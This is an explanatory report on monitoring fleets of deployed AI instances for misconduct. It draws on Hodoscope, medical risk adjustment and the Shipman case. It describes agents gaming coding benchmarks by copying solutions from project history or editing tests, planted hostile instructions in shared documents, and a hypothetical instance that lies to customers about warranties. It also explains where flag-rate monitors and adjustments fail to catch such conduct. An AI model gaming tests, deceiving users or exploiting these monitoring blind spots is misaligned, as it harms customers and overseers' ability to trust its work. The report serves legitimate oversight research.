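Ohlsson and colleagues simulated 200 aircraft with 500 flights each and gave three of them different coefficients. The method picked out exactly those three. The healthy aircraft also varied a little, which made the test more realistic, but it was easy in other respects. The researchers set *λ* so that the method would select three aircraft, which gave it the right number in advance. The planted differences were also very large. For two of the four coefficients, the average shift was more than 13 times the standard deviation among healthy aircraft. They suggest standard statistical criteria for choosing *λ* when the number of abnormal systems is unknown, but they did not use those criteria in the aircraft test.

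The same idea applied to AI instances would compare how often each instance is flagged on a given kind of work. An instance that handles many disputed refunds would look normal if its flag rate on them matched that of other instances. The aircraft model would need changes first, because it predicts a continuous measurement with bell-shaped noise, while flags are yes-or-no events.

The method can run without pooling the raw data, because each system works on its own records and shares only intermediate estimates. In the simulation, this reached nearly the same answer as a central calculation within 15 rounds. Customers who refuse to share conversations might accept this arrangement. Even with unlimited data, however, the method cannot detect a deviation in how a system responds to a condition that no other system experiences. If only one instance ever handles disputed refunds, its peers provide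 no evidence of how a sound copy would handle them.

### Hodoscope

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool that compares groups of AI agents to find misconduct nobody has thought to describe. In one example, an agent was supposed to fix a software bug. Instead of working out the fix, it ran a command that lists a project's past changes and found the official solution there. Zhong and colleagues showed this action to Claude Opus 4.6, which judged it routine and flagged it only after they explained the trick. This was one test on one action, but it shows how a flag rate can miss a whole category of misconduct.

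Hodoscope splits each trajectory into actions, usually tool calls. A language model then summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for the apparent reason. The summary leaves out names of files and projects, so the same kind of step looks similar in different tasks. A standard technique then uses embeddings of the summaries to arrange them on a flat map, with similar ones close together.

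The comparison takes place on this map. For each group of agents, the software estimates how densely the group's actions fill each part of the map, then calculates

difference at a point = density of this group − average density of the other groups

Areas with a large positive difference contain actions that are unusually common in one group. A reviewer can click on points there to read the original actions, or follow a ranked list. Actions rank higher if they come from distinctive areas and are far from those already on the list, which keeps the reviewer from repeatedly reading similar actions. The reviewer, not the software, decides whether an action is wrong.

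Zhong and colleagues tried Hodoscope on more than 63,000 actions from three coding benchmarks:

- *Commit0* asks agents to rewrite code that someone has removed from a project. Comparing 15 models, the researchers found that MiniMax-M2.5 often looked up the original code in the project's history and copied it. Nobody had reported this flaw before. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.
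- *ImpossibleBench* sets tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. The researchers compared GPT-5 on these tasks with GPT-5 on the original, solvable versions. Hodoscope brought out several known kinds of cheating, including edits to the tests themselves.
- *SWE-bench* asks agents to fix real software bugs. The researchers compared the model iQuest-Coder-V1 with four others and rediscovered its known habit of reading solutions from the project's history. The command in question made up only 2% of its actions.

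They measured the saving in human effort by counting the actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching the first clear case of misconduct.

| Order of review | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without the comparison between groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Hodoscope without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope reduced the number of actions a reviewer would need to read by a factor of 6 to 23, compared with reading in random order. The researchers calculated this from the position of the first action that matched a fixed rule, such as an edit to a test file. They did not time independent reviewers, who might read past a suspicious action without recognising it. The researchers' own investigations took less than ten minutes per benchmark and required reading no more than 12 actions.

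Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two benchmarks, a version that favoured the most common kinds of action did almost as well. ImpossibleBench is also the test most like a fleet, because it compares one model with itself under different conditions. Its results varied widely without the group comparison, so the 62 is a rough figure, but the advantage is still encouraging.

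A reviewer's findings can also improve a judge model, though not always. The researchers added six examples from Hodoscope to a judge's instructions on ImpossibleBench. With false alarms held at 5%, GPT-4.1 caught 44% of the cheating, up from 36%. The stronger GPT-5.4-mini, set to reason at length, caught 58%, down from 86%, perhaps because the examples drew its attention away from other kinds of cheating.

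These experiments all compared groups of runs that differed in model or task, and none compared single deployed instances of one model. An operator could treat each instance as a group, but the signal would probably be much weaker. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that misconduct in very few trajectories may not form a visible cluster, and that the method loses its advantage when every group misbehaves equally. The summaries may also remove the evidence. A proper refund and an improper one might both be summarized as "issued a refund, for resolving a complaint", and would then appear at the same point on the map.

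Cost would be a further obstacle in a large fleet. The SWE-bench analysis covered 11,855 actions for about $35. If each of the invented fleet's two million monthly conversations contained five actions, analyzing them at the same price per action would cost about $30,000 a month. Cheaper models would reduce the cost, and in the researchers' tests these models found the first case of misconduct almost as quickly.

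### Has anyone hidden an altered instance in a fleet?

A direct test would run many copies of one model on varied work, secretly alter one, and check whether the comparison ranks it as more suspicious than unaltered copies with unusual work. A limited search of preprints found no such experiment, although one may exist elsewhere. The closest research is on detecting compromised agents within a single system, or compromised runs.

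*When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) describes a method for systems in which several agents work together. It uses activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The method builds a profile from the activations of agents known to be normal and flags any agent whose activations are too far from it. When the agents work in rounds, the method can update the profile with activations from agents that looked normal in the previous round. An undetected compromised agent will then contaminate the profile, so the method updates it gradually. The method does compare agents with each other, but a customer who rents a model usually cannot see its activations. Deployed instances also work independently, with no shared rounds in which to compare them.

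*Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) includes anomaly detectors that learn only from clean runs. It also trains detectors on runs with one set of tools and tests them on runs with another, using 982 runs in one environment and 1,100 in the other. Changing the tools is a useful stand-in for changing deployment conditions. However, the detectors classify individual runs, while an operator needs to know whether an instance's many runs, taken together, show misconduct.

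Tests on single runs also tend to contain a much higher share of attacks than a real fleet would. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) calculated the share of attacks or other anomalies in the test sets used to evaluate earlier detectors, and most were between about 16% and 59%. When one instance in the invented fleet of 1,000 misbehaves, only 0.1% of instances are bad, and the share of bad conversations is even lower if that instance handles most of its work properly.

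## When does a difference in users, tasks or environment look like misbehaviour?

If every conversation has the same 1% chance of drawing a flag, an instance with 40 flags in 2,000 conversations almost certainly differs from its peers. Conversations do not all have the same chance, though. Suppose the invented fleet handles two kinds, and the judge model flags 0.5% of routine enquiries and 3% of refund disputes when an ordinary, sound instance handles them. Across the fleet, 80% of conversations are routine and 20% are disputes, so the expected flag rate is

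0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 3% = 1%

Instance A works for a furniture shop whose deliveries often arrive late, and 60% of its conversations are disputes. Its expected rate is

0.4 × 0.5% + 0.6 × 3% = 2%

A sound copy with the same customers as Instance A would be expected to receive 40 flags a month, 4 from its 800 routine enquiries and 36 from its 1,200 disputes. Instance A received 40. That is 4.5 standard deviations above the fleet average, but its ratio of observed to expected flags is 1.

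Unusual work may explain only part of a high count. With A's mix of work, the standard deviation is about 6.2 flags, so a count of 60 would still be 3.2 standard deviations above the expected count and worth investigating.

### Confounding

Epidemiologists call this kind of distortion confounding. *The disjunctive cause criterion by VanderWeele* (Ikram, 2019) defines a confounder as a common cause of the exposure and the outcome. The exposure is the factor whose effect the researcher wants to know, such as a drug. When an operator compares instances, the exposure is which instance handles a conversation, and the outcome is whether the judge flags it.

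A diagram of this structure has three arrows. One runs from the customer's reason for writing to the instance, because people with late sofas write to the furniture shop. Another runs from the reason to the flag, because disputes look suspicious more often than routine enquiries. The operator cares about the third, which runs from the instance to the flag and represents any difference that A's own conduct makes.

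A plain count of flags mixes the third arrow with the route through the customer's reason. The operator can block that route by comparing A's disputes only with other instances' disputes, and A's routine enquiries only with theirs. The customer's language can also be a confounder, because it affects both which instance a customer reaches and how often the judge makes mistakes.

### How much do users differ?

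Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied this with WildChat, a collection of real conversations that members of the public had with OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They kept the opening messages in English and divided them in three ways:

- by time, into twelve periods;
- by user group, according to how early people joined and how often they wrote;
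- by region, using nine places that included California, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo.

The LENS framework pairs one population of messages with another. This gave 192 settings, with 64 comparing time periods, 56 comparing user groups and 72 comparing regions.

The researchers used several scores to measure how alike two sets of messages were, including MAUVE, which is based on embeddings. MAUVE scores range from near 0 for sets with little in common to near 1 for very similar sets. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96 on average. The average was 0.61 between user groups, 0.54 between periods and 0.05 between regions. The regional score may exaggerate the difference, because the researchers' language filter let through at least one French message from Paris, which they print.

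The researchers also read 90 pairs of messages. Heavy users often sent the same template repeatedly. Later messages tended to be longer and include more formatting instructions. An instance that serves heavy users could look oddly repetitive because of what its users send.

The study's best-known figure, a 73% average loss, is the share of head-to-head comparisons a model lost, not a drop in its performance. Seegmiller and Preum trained small open models further on one population's messages, paired with answers from OpenAI's models. For each setting, they also trained a second model, from the same starting model, on messages that represented the population under test. Both models then answered 100 new messages from that population, and GPT-4o picked the better answer each time. On average, the model trained on the other population lost 73% of these comparisons.

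The average also combines very different results. Models trained on a different user group lost 87% of contests and won 2%, and those trained on a different region lost 88% and won 1%. Models trained on earlier messages lost only 44% and won 37%, perhaps partly because their rival had also learned from the earlier periods.

These contests were between models with different weights, so the 73% is not direct evidence of how much flag rates vary between instances of one fixed model. The MAUVE scores are more useful here because they describe the messages. Based on these scores, two instances with different users probably receive very different requests, but the study did not measure whether such differences change how often a judge flags a sound instance.

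### When the instance causes its own difficult work

Instance C also has 1,200 disputes, 800 routine enquiries and 40 flags. Unlike A, it works for a shop with ordinary customers, and a copy that behaved properly in its place would have had disputes in only 20% of its conversations. C has been telling customers that their valid warranties have expired. The judge cannot look up purchase dates, so these conversations look like polite answers to routine questions. Many of the customers later find their receipts and write back angrily, and the operator's software records the new conversations as disputes. C handles these disputes no worse than other copies handle theirs.

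C's conduct caused about 20 of its 40 flags, since a copy that behaved properly would have received only about 20. But an operator who compares C with other copies within each type of task will clear it, because they will expect 4 flags from the routine enquiries and 36 from the disputes, which matches what C received.

The arrows now run from C's conduct to the disputes and from the disputes to the flags. Epidemiologists call a step in the middle of such a chain a mediator, and the mistake of adjusting for one is called overadjustment. *Not always towards the null*, a paper on this type of error, explains that the adjustment closes the path through the mediator, so the researcher no longer measures the exposure's total effect.

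Medicine has more familiar cases. Obesity raises the risk of diabetes and heart disease, which can both kill. *How Dangerous Is Obesity?* points out that a study comparing obese and slimmer people with the same diseases leaves out much of the harm that obesity does. It cites a review by Flegal and colleagues, who judged 34 of 97 studies to be "possibly over-adjusted" in this way.

Overadjustment can also make a good instance look bad. Suppose an instance settles complaints early so well that only 5% of its conversations become disputes. Those are the hardest disputes, so the judge flags 6% of them instead of the usual 3%. The instance gets about 15.5 flags a month, while a typical copy would get 20 from the same customers. But an operator who compares copies within task types would expect only 12.5, so the instance appears to have 24% too many.

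In all these cases, the operator needs to know how a sound copy would have done with the same customers from the start. A sound copy would have faced the same 1,200 disputes in A's place and 400 in C's. Statisticians who advised the US agency that runs Medicare asked nearly the same question about hospitals. According to the Institute of Mathematical Statistics, the statisticians sought in their white paper to compare each hospital's results with those expected if the same patients had received care that met the national norm.

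### Telling A from C

The monthly totals for A and C are identical, even when broken down by task, so the operator needs other information. Timing is the most useful, because a condition that existed before the instance acted cannot be a result of its conduct.

Hospitals have to make the same distinction, between illnesses patients bring with them and those they acquire on the ward. Pneumonia on arrival makes a patient harder to treat, but pneumonia that develops after an operation may be a sign of poor care. A formula that treats the two alike will count harm the hospital caused as part of how sick its patients already were. In *Impact of Present-on-admission Indicators on Risk-adjusted Hospital Mortality Measurement*, Dalton, Glance and colleagues (2013) noted that an existing American risk index used every diagnosis from a patient's stay without separating the two kinds, and they set out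 to develop an index that did.

An operator could apply the same idea by classifying each conversation from the customer's first message, before the instance has replied. This would catch an instance that turns routine enquiries into disputes within a single conversation, but not C, whose customers are already angry when they write back. For C, the operator has to link conversations by customer and classify each customer by their first contact with the instance. This would show that about 800 of C's 1,200 disputes involve people who had first asked C a routine question about a warranty.

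VanderWeele's disjunctive cause criterion, a general rule for choosing what to adjust for, also relies on timing. *Principles of confounder selection* gives the rule, which is to adjust for any condition that precedes the exposure and causes the exposure, the outcome or both. A's disputes qualify because the customers' complaints came first, but C's disputes do not.

The rule has an exception. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* warns that adjusting for something that affects only the exposure can amplify the bias from an unmeasured confounder. Suppose a customer's account number largely decides which instance answers but has no effect on flags. Among customers with similar account numbers, which instance answers will depend mostly on other causes, and one of those may be an unmeasured confounder, such as angry customers asking to be transferred. The operator does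 better not to adjust for account numbers.

Customers and the instance may both contribute to a condition. If C's customers would have brought disputes in 40% of conversations anyway and C provoked disputes in another 20%, a sound copy would have had 30 flags. Comparing C with the fleet average of 20 overstates its excess, while comparing within task types, where the expected count is 40, hides the excess entirely. Running both comparisons takes little work, and if their results differ widely, the operator should find out where the difficult work came from.

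### Conditions that cause misconduct

Some conditions that precede an instance's conduct also cause it to misbehave. For example, a shared document may contain hostile instructions that change the instance's conduct, which then raises its flag rate. An operator who applied VanderWeele's rule mechanically would adjust for the document, because it preceded the conduct and raises the flag rate. Every affected instance would then look normal compared with the others that read the same document.

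Whether to adjust for a difference between instances depends on what the operator wants to find out. If several instances retrieve the same document, comparing them with each other can show whether one behaves worse than the rest. Comparing the whole group with similar instances that never saw the document can show whether the document makes behaviour worse. *The curse of dimensionality*, a study of childhood diarrhoea in Kenya, explains why one analysis cannot answer both kinds of question. If one risk factor affects a second, and both affect the illness, researchers must adjust for the first to measure the effect of the second, but must leave the second out of the analysis to measure the full effect of the first.

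Hardware differences can also look like misbehaviour. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs) and aims for the same quality on all of them. Two of the three faults in its 2025 postmortem arose on TPU servers. One was the misconfiguration that put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other came from new code for choosing the next word, which exposed a bug in the compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for the chip. The bug made a shortcut for finding the most probable words sometimes return completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

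If such a fault raises the flag rate of every TPU instance, an operator who compares TPU instances only with each other will find no outliers, as with the 100 instances that shared a tool. The operator would see the difference by comparing them with instances that do similar work on other chips.

Comparing only within one cloud service can have the same effect. The routing error, which affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at its worst, never affected more than 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and affected less than 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. A Bedrock customer who compared only Bedrock instances would have had very few misrouted requests to find. Anthropic reports that each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. Comparing platforms could have revealed a pattern, but the operator would still need to compare similar tasks, because platforms also have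 different customers.

None of these faults was misconduct. A faulty chip changes the records even though every instance has followed its instructions, so it is a confounder for an operator looking for instances that disobey. If the operator instead wants to know whether customers are getting sound answers, the comparison should find the faulty chip.

| Role of the condition | Order of the arrows | Example | Adjust for it? |
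|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | From the condition to both the choice of instance and the flags | Disputes that A's customers bring | Yes |
| Consequence of misconduct | From conduct to the condition to the flags | Disputes that C provokes | No |
| Cause of misconduct | From the condition to conduct to the flags | A shared document with hostile instructions | No when looking for misconduct; yes when checking whether one instance is worse than others with the same document |

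### The doctors flagged after the Shipman murders

The best-documented example of this problem comes from medicine. A public inquiry concluded that Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, had murdered more than 200 of his patients. Researchers then asked whether routinely comparing death rates could have exposed him.

Aylin, Best and colleagues (2003), in *Following Shipman*, analysed deaths among the patients of 1,009 family doctors in five English health authorities between 1993 and 1999. They used cumulative sum charts, which add up excess deaths over time and raise an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. Shipman's total crossed it, but so did those of 32 other doctors, even though the researchers adjusted for patients' ages and allowed for some unmeasured differences between patients. They thought most of the other alarms were probably due to poor data and to the share of each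 doctor's patients who lived in nursing homes or hospices.

At a stricter threshold, 11 doctors besides Shipman still stood out, and the inquiry asked local health organisations to investigate them. Five worked in West Sussex. *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates* (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005) adjusted more finely for age and sex and found that all five still had more patient deaths than expected. The table shows each doctor's patient deaths in the year of the alarm, as a percentage of the number expected at West Sussex rates, and where the patients died.

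| Doctor | Deaths as a percentage of expected | Died in nursing homes or private hospitals | Died in residential homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 145% | 10% | 54% |
| 2 | 227% | 61% | 7% |
| 3 | 239% | 60% | 0% |
| 4 | 145% | 29% | 34% |
| 5 | 173% | 30% | 21% |

The doctors with the highest death rates also had the largest shares of deaths in nursing homes, with a correlation of 0.95. Billett and colleagues concluded that these doctors' rates were most likely high because they had many care-home residents as patients.

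Their figures allow a rough estimate of how many of the extra deaths nursing homes explain. The five doctors had 257 deaths where about 147 were expected, an excess of 110. Nursing homes and private hospitals accounted for 22% of all deaths in West Sussex, so about 32 of the expected 147 would have occurred there. The actual number was 94, which is 62 more. On this estimate, nursing homes explain a little over half of the excess. They cannot explain the first doctor's high rate, because only 5 of that doctor's 50 deaths occurred there. But another 27 occurred in residential homes, so care homes in general may account for much of the remainder.

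*An investigation into general practitioners associated with high patient mortality* (Mohammed, Rathbone and colleagues, 2004) followed two other flagged doctors, in the West Midlands, from 1993 to 2000. Deaths in nursing homes statistically explained 87% of the yearly variation in one doctor's excess deaths and 89% in the other's.

These correlations are weaker evidence of innocence than they look, because a doctor who murdered nursing-home residents would also have high total deaths and a large share of them in nursing homes. Billett and colleagues wanted the number of nursing-home residents on each doctor's list, which describes the doctor's patients before the deaths being studied, but the patient registration database did not record it. They also pointed out that care in nursing homes can be poor, so attributing a high death rate to a "nursing-home effect" is problematic without knowing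 how many deaths to expect there under good care.

As a separate check, two experienced family doctors reviewed the notes of 153 patients whose death certificates the five doctors had signed. In 114 cases, at least one reviewer would have signed too. In the other 39, the notes contained too little information for either reviewer to be confident of signing. The reviewers found no sign of poor care, but they knew which doctors were under investigation and had no notes from other doctors' patients for comparison. The review cost several thousand pounds.

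An operator could check both A and C by reading a sample of their conversations. The transcripts alone would not expose C, because its false answers about warranties look like true ones. The operator would also need the purchase dates, which the shop holds.

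## How are differences in users, tasks and environments adjusted for?

Reading transcripts for every instance is impractical, so an operator first needs a way to correct the counts. The correction that requires the fewest assumptions is to compare instances only on conversations of the same kind, as with Instance A's disputes. These kinds are called strata.

Instance B runs a help desk for a bookshop. Last month it had 25 flags in 2,000 conversations, a rate of 1.25%. This count is about 1.1 standard deviations above the fleet average of 20 and inside even the 95% limits. But only 5% of B's conversations were disputes, compared with 20% across the fleet.

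| Kind of conversation | B's conversations | Flags a sound copy would expect | Flags B received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine enquiries | 1,900 | 9.5 | 19 |
| Refund disputes | 100 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 2,000 | 12.5 | 25 |

B has twice the expected flags in both strata. Its easy work had hidden this.

The comparison assumes only that, within a stratum, instance B's conversations are no harder than other instances' conversations. Finer strata make this assumption more believable but leave less data in each. For example, dividing conversations by ten tasks, eight languages and five sets of tools makes 400 strata, so an instance with 2,000 conversations a month has an average of five in each.

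### The observed-to-expected ratio

To get one figure per instance, an operator can add the strata together again:

observed-to-expected ratio = *O* / Σ (*nₖ* × *rₖ*)

Here *O* is the number of flags the instance received, *nₖ* is its number of conversations in stratum *k*, and *rₖ* is the rate at which the judge flags such conversations when sound instances handle them. In practice, *rₖ* usually comes from the other instances in the fleet. For B, the ratio is

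25 / (1,900 × 0.005 + 100 × 0.03) = 25 / 12.5 = 2.0

With B's mix of work, the standard deviation is about 3.5 flags, so B's count is a little over 3.5 standard deviations above the expected number. A sound copy would have about a 1 in 900 chance of reaching 25 flags. In a fleet of 1,000, chance alone could still produce a result this extreme in most months, so the ratio is a reason to read B's transcripts but doesn't prove that B is misbehaving.

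Statisticians call this calculation indirect standardisation. It compares each instance with a sound copy doing the same work, but it does not rank instances fairly against each other. Suppose two instances behave identically, handling routine enquiries normally but drawing twice the usual number of flags on disputes. If disputes are 5% of the first instance's work, it gets 15.5 flags where 12.5 are expected, a ratio of 1.24. If they are 60% of the second instance's work, it gets 76 where 40 are expected, a ratio of 1.9.

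Direct standardisation adjusts for differences in workload by applying each instance's own flag rates to the fleet's mix of work. If that mix is 80% routine enquiries and 20% disputes, A has a standardised rate of 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 6% = 1.6%, and B has 2%. The drawback is that a few flags in a small stratum can change the standardised rate substantially. One more flagged dispute would raise B's rate by 0.2 percentage points, while one more flagged routine enquiry would raise it by only 0.04.

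The method also fails when an instance has no conversations in some stratum. *Direct risk standardisation* tried it on 146 English hospitals, all of which lacked patients with some combinations of characteristics. The combinations present in a hospital often carried less than 80% of the total weight, so the researchers scaled up the weights. Two of the eight worst hospitals by this method were not among the worst 40 when the researchers standardised on patients' predicted risk instead. The second method agreed closely with an English mortality index based on observed and expected deaths. The observed-to-expected ratio is therefore the safer choice for instances with few conversations.

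### Predicting flags with regression

With 400 strata, many of the rates *rₖ* would rest on very few conversations. Regression gets round this by estimating the effect of each condition separately and combining them. For yes-or-no events such as flags, the usual form is logistic regression:

log(*q* / (1 − *q*)) = *b₀* + *b₁* × dispute + *b₂* × Spanish + …

where *q* is the probability that the judge flags a conversation handled by a sound instance, and "dispute" and "Spanish" are 1 if the description applies and 0 if not. The software chooses the *b* values that best fit the fleet's records. Adding up *q* over all of an instance's conversations gives its expected flags, which go into the same ratio as before. Heijink, Koolman and colleagues (2008), in *Measuring and explaining mortality in Dutch hospitals*, used this method to calculate expected deaths.

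The 400 combinations now need only 21 coefficients, but the operator has to assume that Spanish multiplies the odds of a flag by the same factor in every task. If the judge wrongly flags only angry Spanish, the regression will spread that error over all Spanish conversations. It will predict too many flags for an instance that answers routine questions in Spanish and too few for one that handles Spanish disputes. An analyst can add a term for the combination of language and task, but has to suspect the problem first.

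Regression can adjust only for conditions that were recorded. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data*, a set of guidelines for studies of joint replacement, points out that adjustment requires all the predictive factors to be known and recorded, which they seldom are. It advises readers to expect some confounding even after adjustment.

### How far does adjustment move the results?

*Risk-adjustment of diabetes health outcomes improves the accuracy of performance benchmarking* (Danek, Earnest and colleagues, 2018) compared 49 Australian diabetes centres with 4,670 patients. It separated type 1 from type 2 diabetes, then fitted a regression for each of four outcomes: blood sugar, cholesterol, blood pressure and severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar). A centre could be an outlier on more than one outcome.

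| Results outside the 99.8% limits | Before adjustment | Of these, within the limits afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than expected | 27 | 22 |
| Better than expected | 15 | 13 |

One centre that had looked ordinary also became an outlier on the bad side.

Danek and colleagues call the 22 results false positives, but they had no independent check on the quality of care. Their models adjusted for complications of diabetes, which can result partly from earlier poor care, so some of the 22 may be cases of overadjustment. All five bad results that remained after adjustment concerned severe hypoglycaemia. Four were for type 2 patients, for whom the model of that outcome adjusted only for years since diagnosis. Those four results could just as easily be due to inadequate adjustment as to poor care.

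Adjustment made much less difference in Switzerland. Vach, Lädermann and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying patient-reported and clinician-reported outcome measures to compare providers*, followed 973 patients who had the same keyhole shoulder operation at 19 clinics. The researchers tried five approaches: no adjustment, all 54 available variables, an automatic selection for each outcome, and two short fixed lists. For most patient-reported outcomes, adjustment reduced the variation between clinics by no more than 20%. It moved a clinic's result by an average of 5% to 10% of the distance between the best and worst clinics, and the largest move was rarely over 30%.

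Adjusting for a short list of routinely recorded variables often worked about as well as adjusting for a longer one. The choice of outcome could matter more than the number of variables. For example, one clinic was among the best on a scale of shoulder stiffness but among the worst on measured strength.

The two studies measured different things, which explains part of the contrast. A small shift can move a centre across a control limit if it was already close. The patients also differed. Everyone in the Swiss study had the same operation, whereas the Australian centres ranged from specialist hospitals to community clinics. By analogy, adjustment should matter little if every instance in a fleet does the same narrow job, and a great deal if their jobs vary. Vach and colleagues also found a greater need for adjustment when they compared individual surgeons instead of clinics, which suggests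 that an operator should take more care over adjustment when comparing single instances than when comparing whole customers.

Results depend on the adjustment method, so the systematic review *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates* recommends repeating the analysis with different adjustments. Few of the studies it covered had done so. If B's ratio stays near 2 whether the operator adjusts for task alone, for task and language, or for everything on record, the high ratio probably isn't due to the choice of variables.

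### Matching similar instances

An operator can compare B's flag count directly with the counts of instances that do similar work, instead of modelling how each condition affects flags. B's peer group might be the instances at other small shops where 3% to 7% of conversations are disputes. Similar shops may also be alike in ways nobody recorded, such as how patient their customers are. But the operator has to know which similarities matter, and similar instances have to exist.

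Engineers call a group of similar units within a fleet a sub-fleet. Michau and Fink (2019), in *Unsupervised Fault Detection in Varying Operating Conditions*, looked for similar units among 112 gas turbines of similar design that ran in different environments. Twelve had developed a fault in a stator vane, a part that directs air through the compressor. The researchers wanted to monitor each of the 12 after only two months of operation, which was too short to observe every normal condition, so they added a year of data from one of the 100 healthy turbines.

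They counted a model as valid if it caught the fault and raised false alarms on less than 15% of healthy readings.

| Data that defined healthy behaviour | Turbines with a valid model, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| The turbine's own first two months | 4 |
| The turbine's own first nine months | 8 |
| Its own first two months, with later data added every two weeks if they raised few alarms | 7 |
| Two months, plus a year from the most similar turbine | 6 or 7, depending on the measure of similarity |
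| Two months, plus a year from another turbine after alignment | 10 |

Alignment, the method in the last row, uses two neural networks. The first reduces each reading to ten numbers, and the second learns to identify which turbine the reading came from using those numbers. The first network is trained to make that identification impossible while keeping readings that were far apart from moving closer together. The ten numbers should then describe a turbine's condition and not its location or usual load.

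For four of the 12 turbines, none of the 100 healthy turbines gave a valid model without alignment. With alignment, between 18 and 86 of them worked for each of the four, but none of the similarity measures predicted well which ones would. The test was also lenient, because a fault counted as caught if the model raised a single alarm after the experts had detected it. The aligned models still raised false alarms on 4.8% of healthy readings on average, or roughly 1,900 alarms per turbine over nine months.

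Alignment would be riskier with AI instances because it removes whatever distinguishes one unit from another. If instance B had misbehaved since its first day, alignment would also remove the differences caused by its misconduct.

A monitor that keeps adapting to new conditions may also adapt to a fault. *Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions* (Sun and Fink, 2025) addresses this problem with a method called TARD, which separates control variables, such as how much air and water operators feed into a system, from sensor measurements, such as the resulting pressures. A neural network learns to reproduce healthy sensor measurements, and a large error counts as a sign of a fault. When conditions change, a small added module corrects the network's predictions. The module adapts only to the control variables, so it doesn't learn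 to treat faulty sensor readings as normal.

Sun and Fink tested TARD on nine kinds of planted fault in two test facilities that pump mixtures of air and water, with oil added in one of them. TARD had a higher F1 score than a model that did not adapt for every fault. The largest rise was from 0.11 to 0.69, for a diverted flow. But a higher F1 did not always mean that TARD was better at separating faulty readings from healthy ones. For a blocked air line, F1 rose from 0.43 to 0.70 because TARD moved the alarm threshold to a better place, while a second measure, of how well a method ranks faulty readings above healthy ones at any threshold, stayed at 0.61. In one of the tests under steady conditions, F1 was only 0.34 with TARD and 0.32 without adaptation.

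An operator could apply the same division to AI instances by letting the baseline adapt to an instance's tasks, languages and tools, but never to its flags. However, an instance can change its own mix of work, as Instance C did when it provoked disputes, whereas engineers set the air flow themselves.

### Comparing changes over time

All the methods so far fail if an important condition is missing from the records. Suppose an instance works for a phone company whose customers swear a lot, and the judge flags swearing. The instance has had about 40 flags every month since launch where the operator's model expects 20, and no recorded variable explains it. The operator can still check whether the instance has changed, using its own past as the baseline and its peers to allow for changes that affect everyone:

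relative change = (instance now / instance before) / (peers now / peers before)

If the operator installs a stricter judge and flags rise by 30% across the fleet, the phone company's instance should go from 40 flags to 52. Its relative change would then be 1.3 / 1.3, or 1, so the instance's rise needs no separate explanation. If it went to 80 flags instead, the relative change would be 2 / 1.3, or about 1.5.

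Comparing each instance's change over time with that of its peers cancels out unrecorded conditions that stay the same. The operator must also assume that a sound instance would have changed as much as its peers did. That assumption would fail if a new judge were especially strict about swearing and some instances' transcripts contained more of it than others. The method also cannot detect misconduct that was present from the start.

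If the mix of work changes too, the operator can use observed-to-expected ratios in the formula instead of raw counts, but should then track the observed and expected counts separately. *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio* (Mohammed and Stevens, 2013) examines an English hospital trust whose ratio rose from 99 to 118 in a year, on a scale where 100 means as many deaths as expected. Separate plots of observed and expected deaths showed that observed deaths were steady and the ratio had risen because expected deaths had fallen.

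### When adjustment adds bias

A hospital's expected deaths can fall because its patients are healthier or because staff have recorded fewer of their illnesses. In the second case, adjustment makes a safe hospital look dangerous. The underlying mistake is to assume that a risk factor has the same relation to the outcome in every group when it does not. Nicholl (2007) named this the constant risk fallacy in *Case‐mix adjustment in non‐randomised observational evaluations*.

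Adjustment can make a fair comparison unfair when the data used to adjust are recorded less completely in one place than another. *Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios* (Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues, 2009) illustrates this with two invented hospitals. In each, 1,500 of 7,000 patients die, and the patients are equally ill and equally well treated. The first hospital records every patient's other illnesses correctly, so its expected deaths are also 1,500 and its mortality ratio (actual deaths as a percentage of expected deaths) is 100. The second leaves out many illnesses, which makes its patients look healthier on paper, so its expected deaths drop to 743 and its ratio rises to 202.

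The same could have happened to Instance B. Suppose 20% of its conversations were really disputes but the bookshop's software labelled only 5% that way. A sound copy would have had 20 flags, not 12.5, so B's 25 flags would not be unusual.

The problem can also arise without recording errors. Emergency patients are usually very ill, so a mortality model predicts many deaths among them. But some hospitals also admit people with minor injuries as emergencies. The model then predicts too many deaths at those hospitals, which makes them look better than they are. Likewise, if a shop filed every mild complaint as a dispute, the expected number of flags for its instance would be too high, which could hide real misconduct.

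Mohammed and colleagues looked for signs of both problems in four English hospitals with published ratios from 88 to 143. They tested for interactions by checking whether each variable had the same relation to death in every hospital as in the national model. Sex and neighbourhood deprivation did, but emergency admission raised the odds of death in these hospitals by between 38% and 355% more than the model allowed for. The index of other illnesses also had a different relation to death in the first two years. This mismatch faded as the hospitals recorded more diagnoses per patient, which suggests that recording practices were at least partly responsible.

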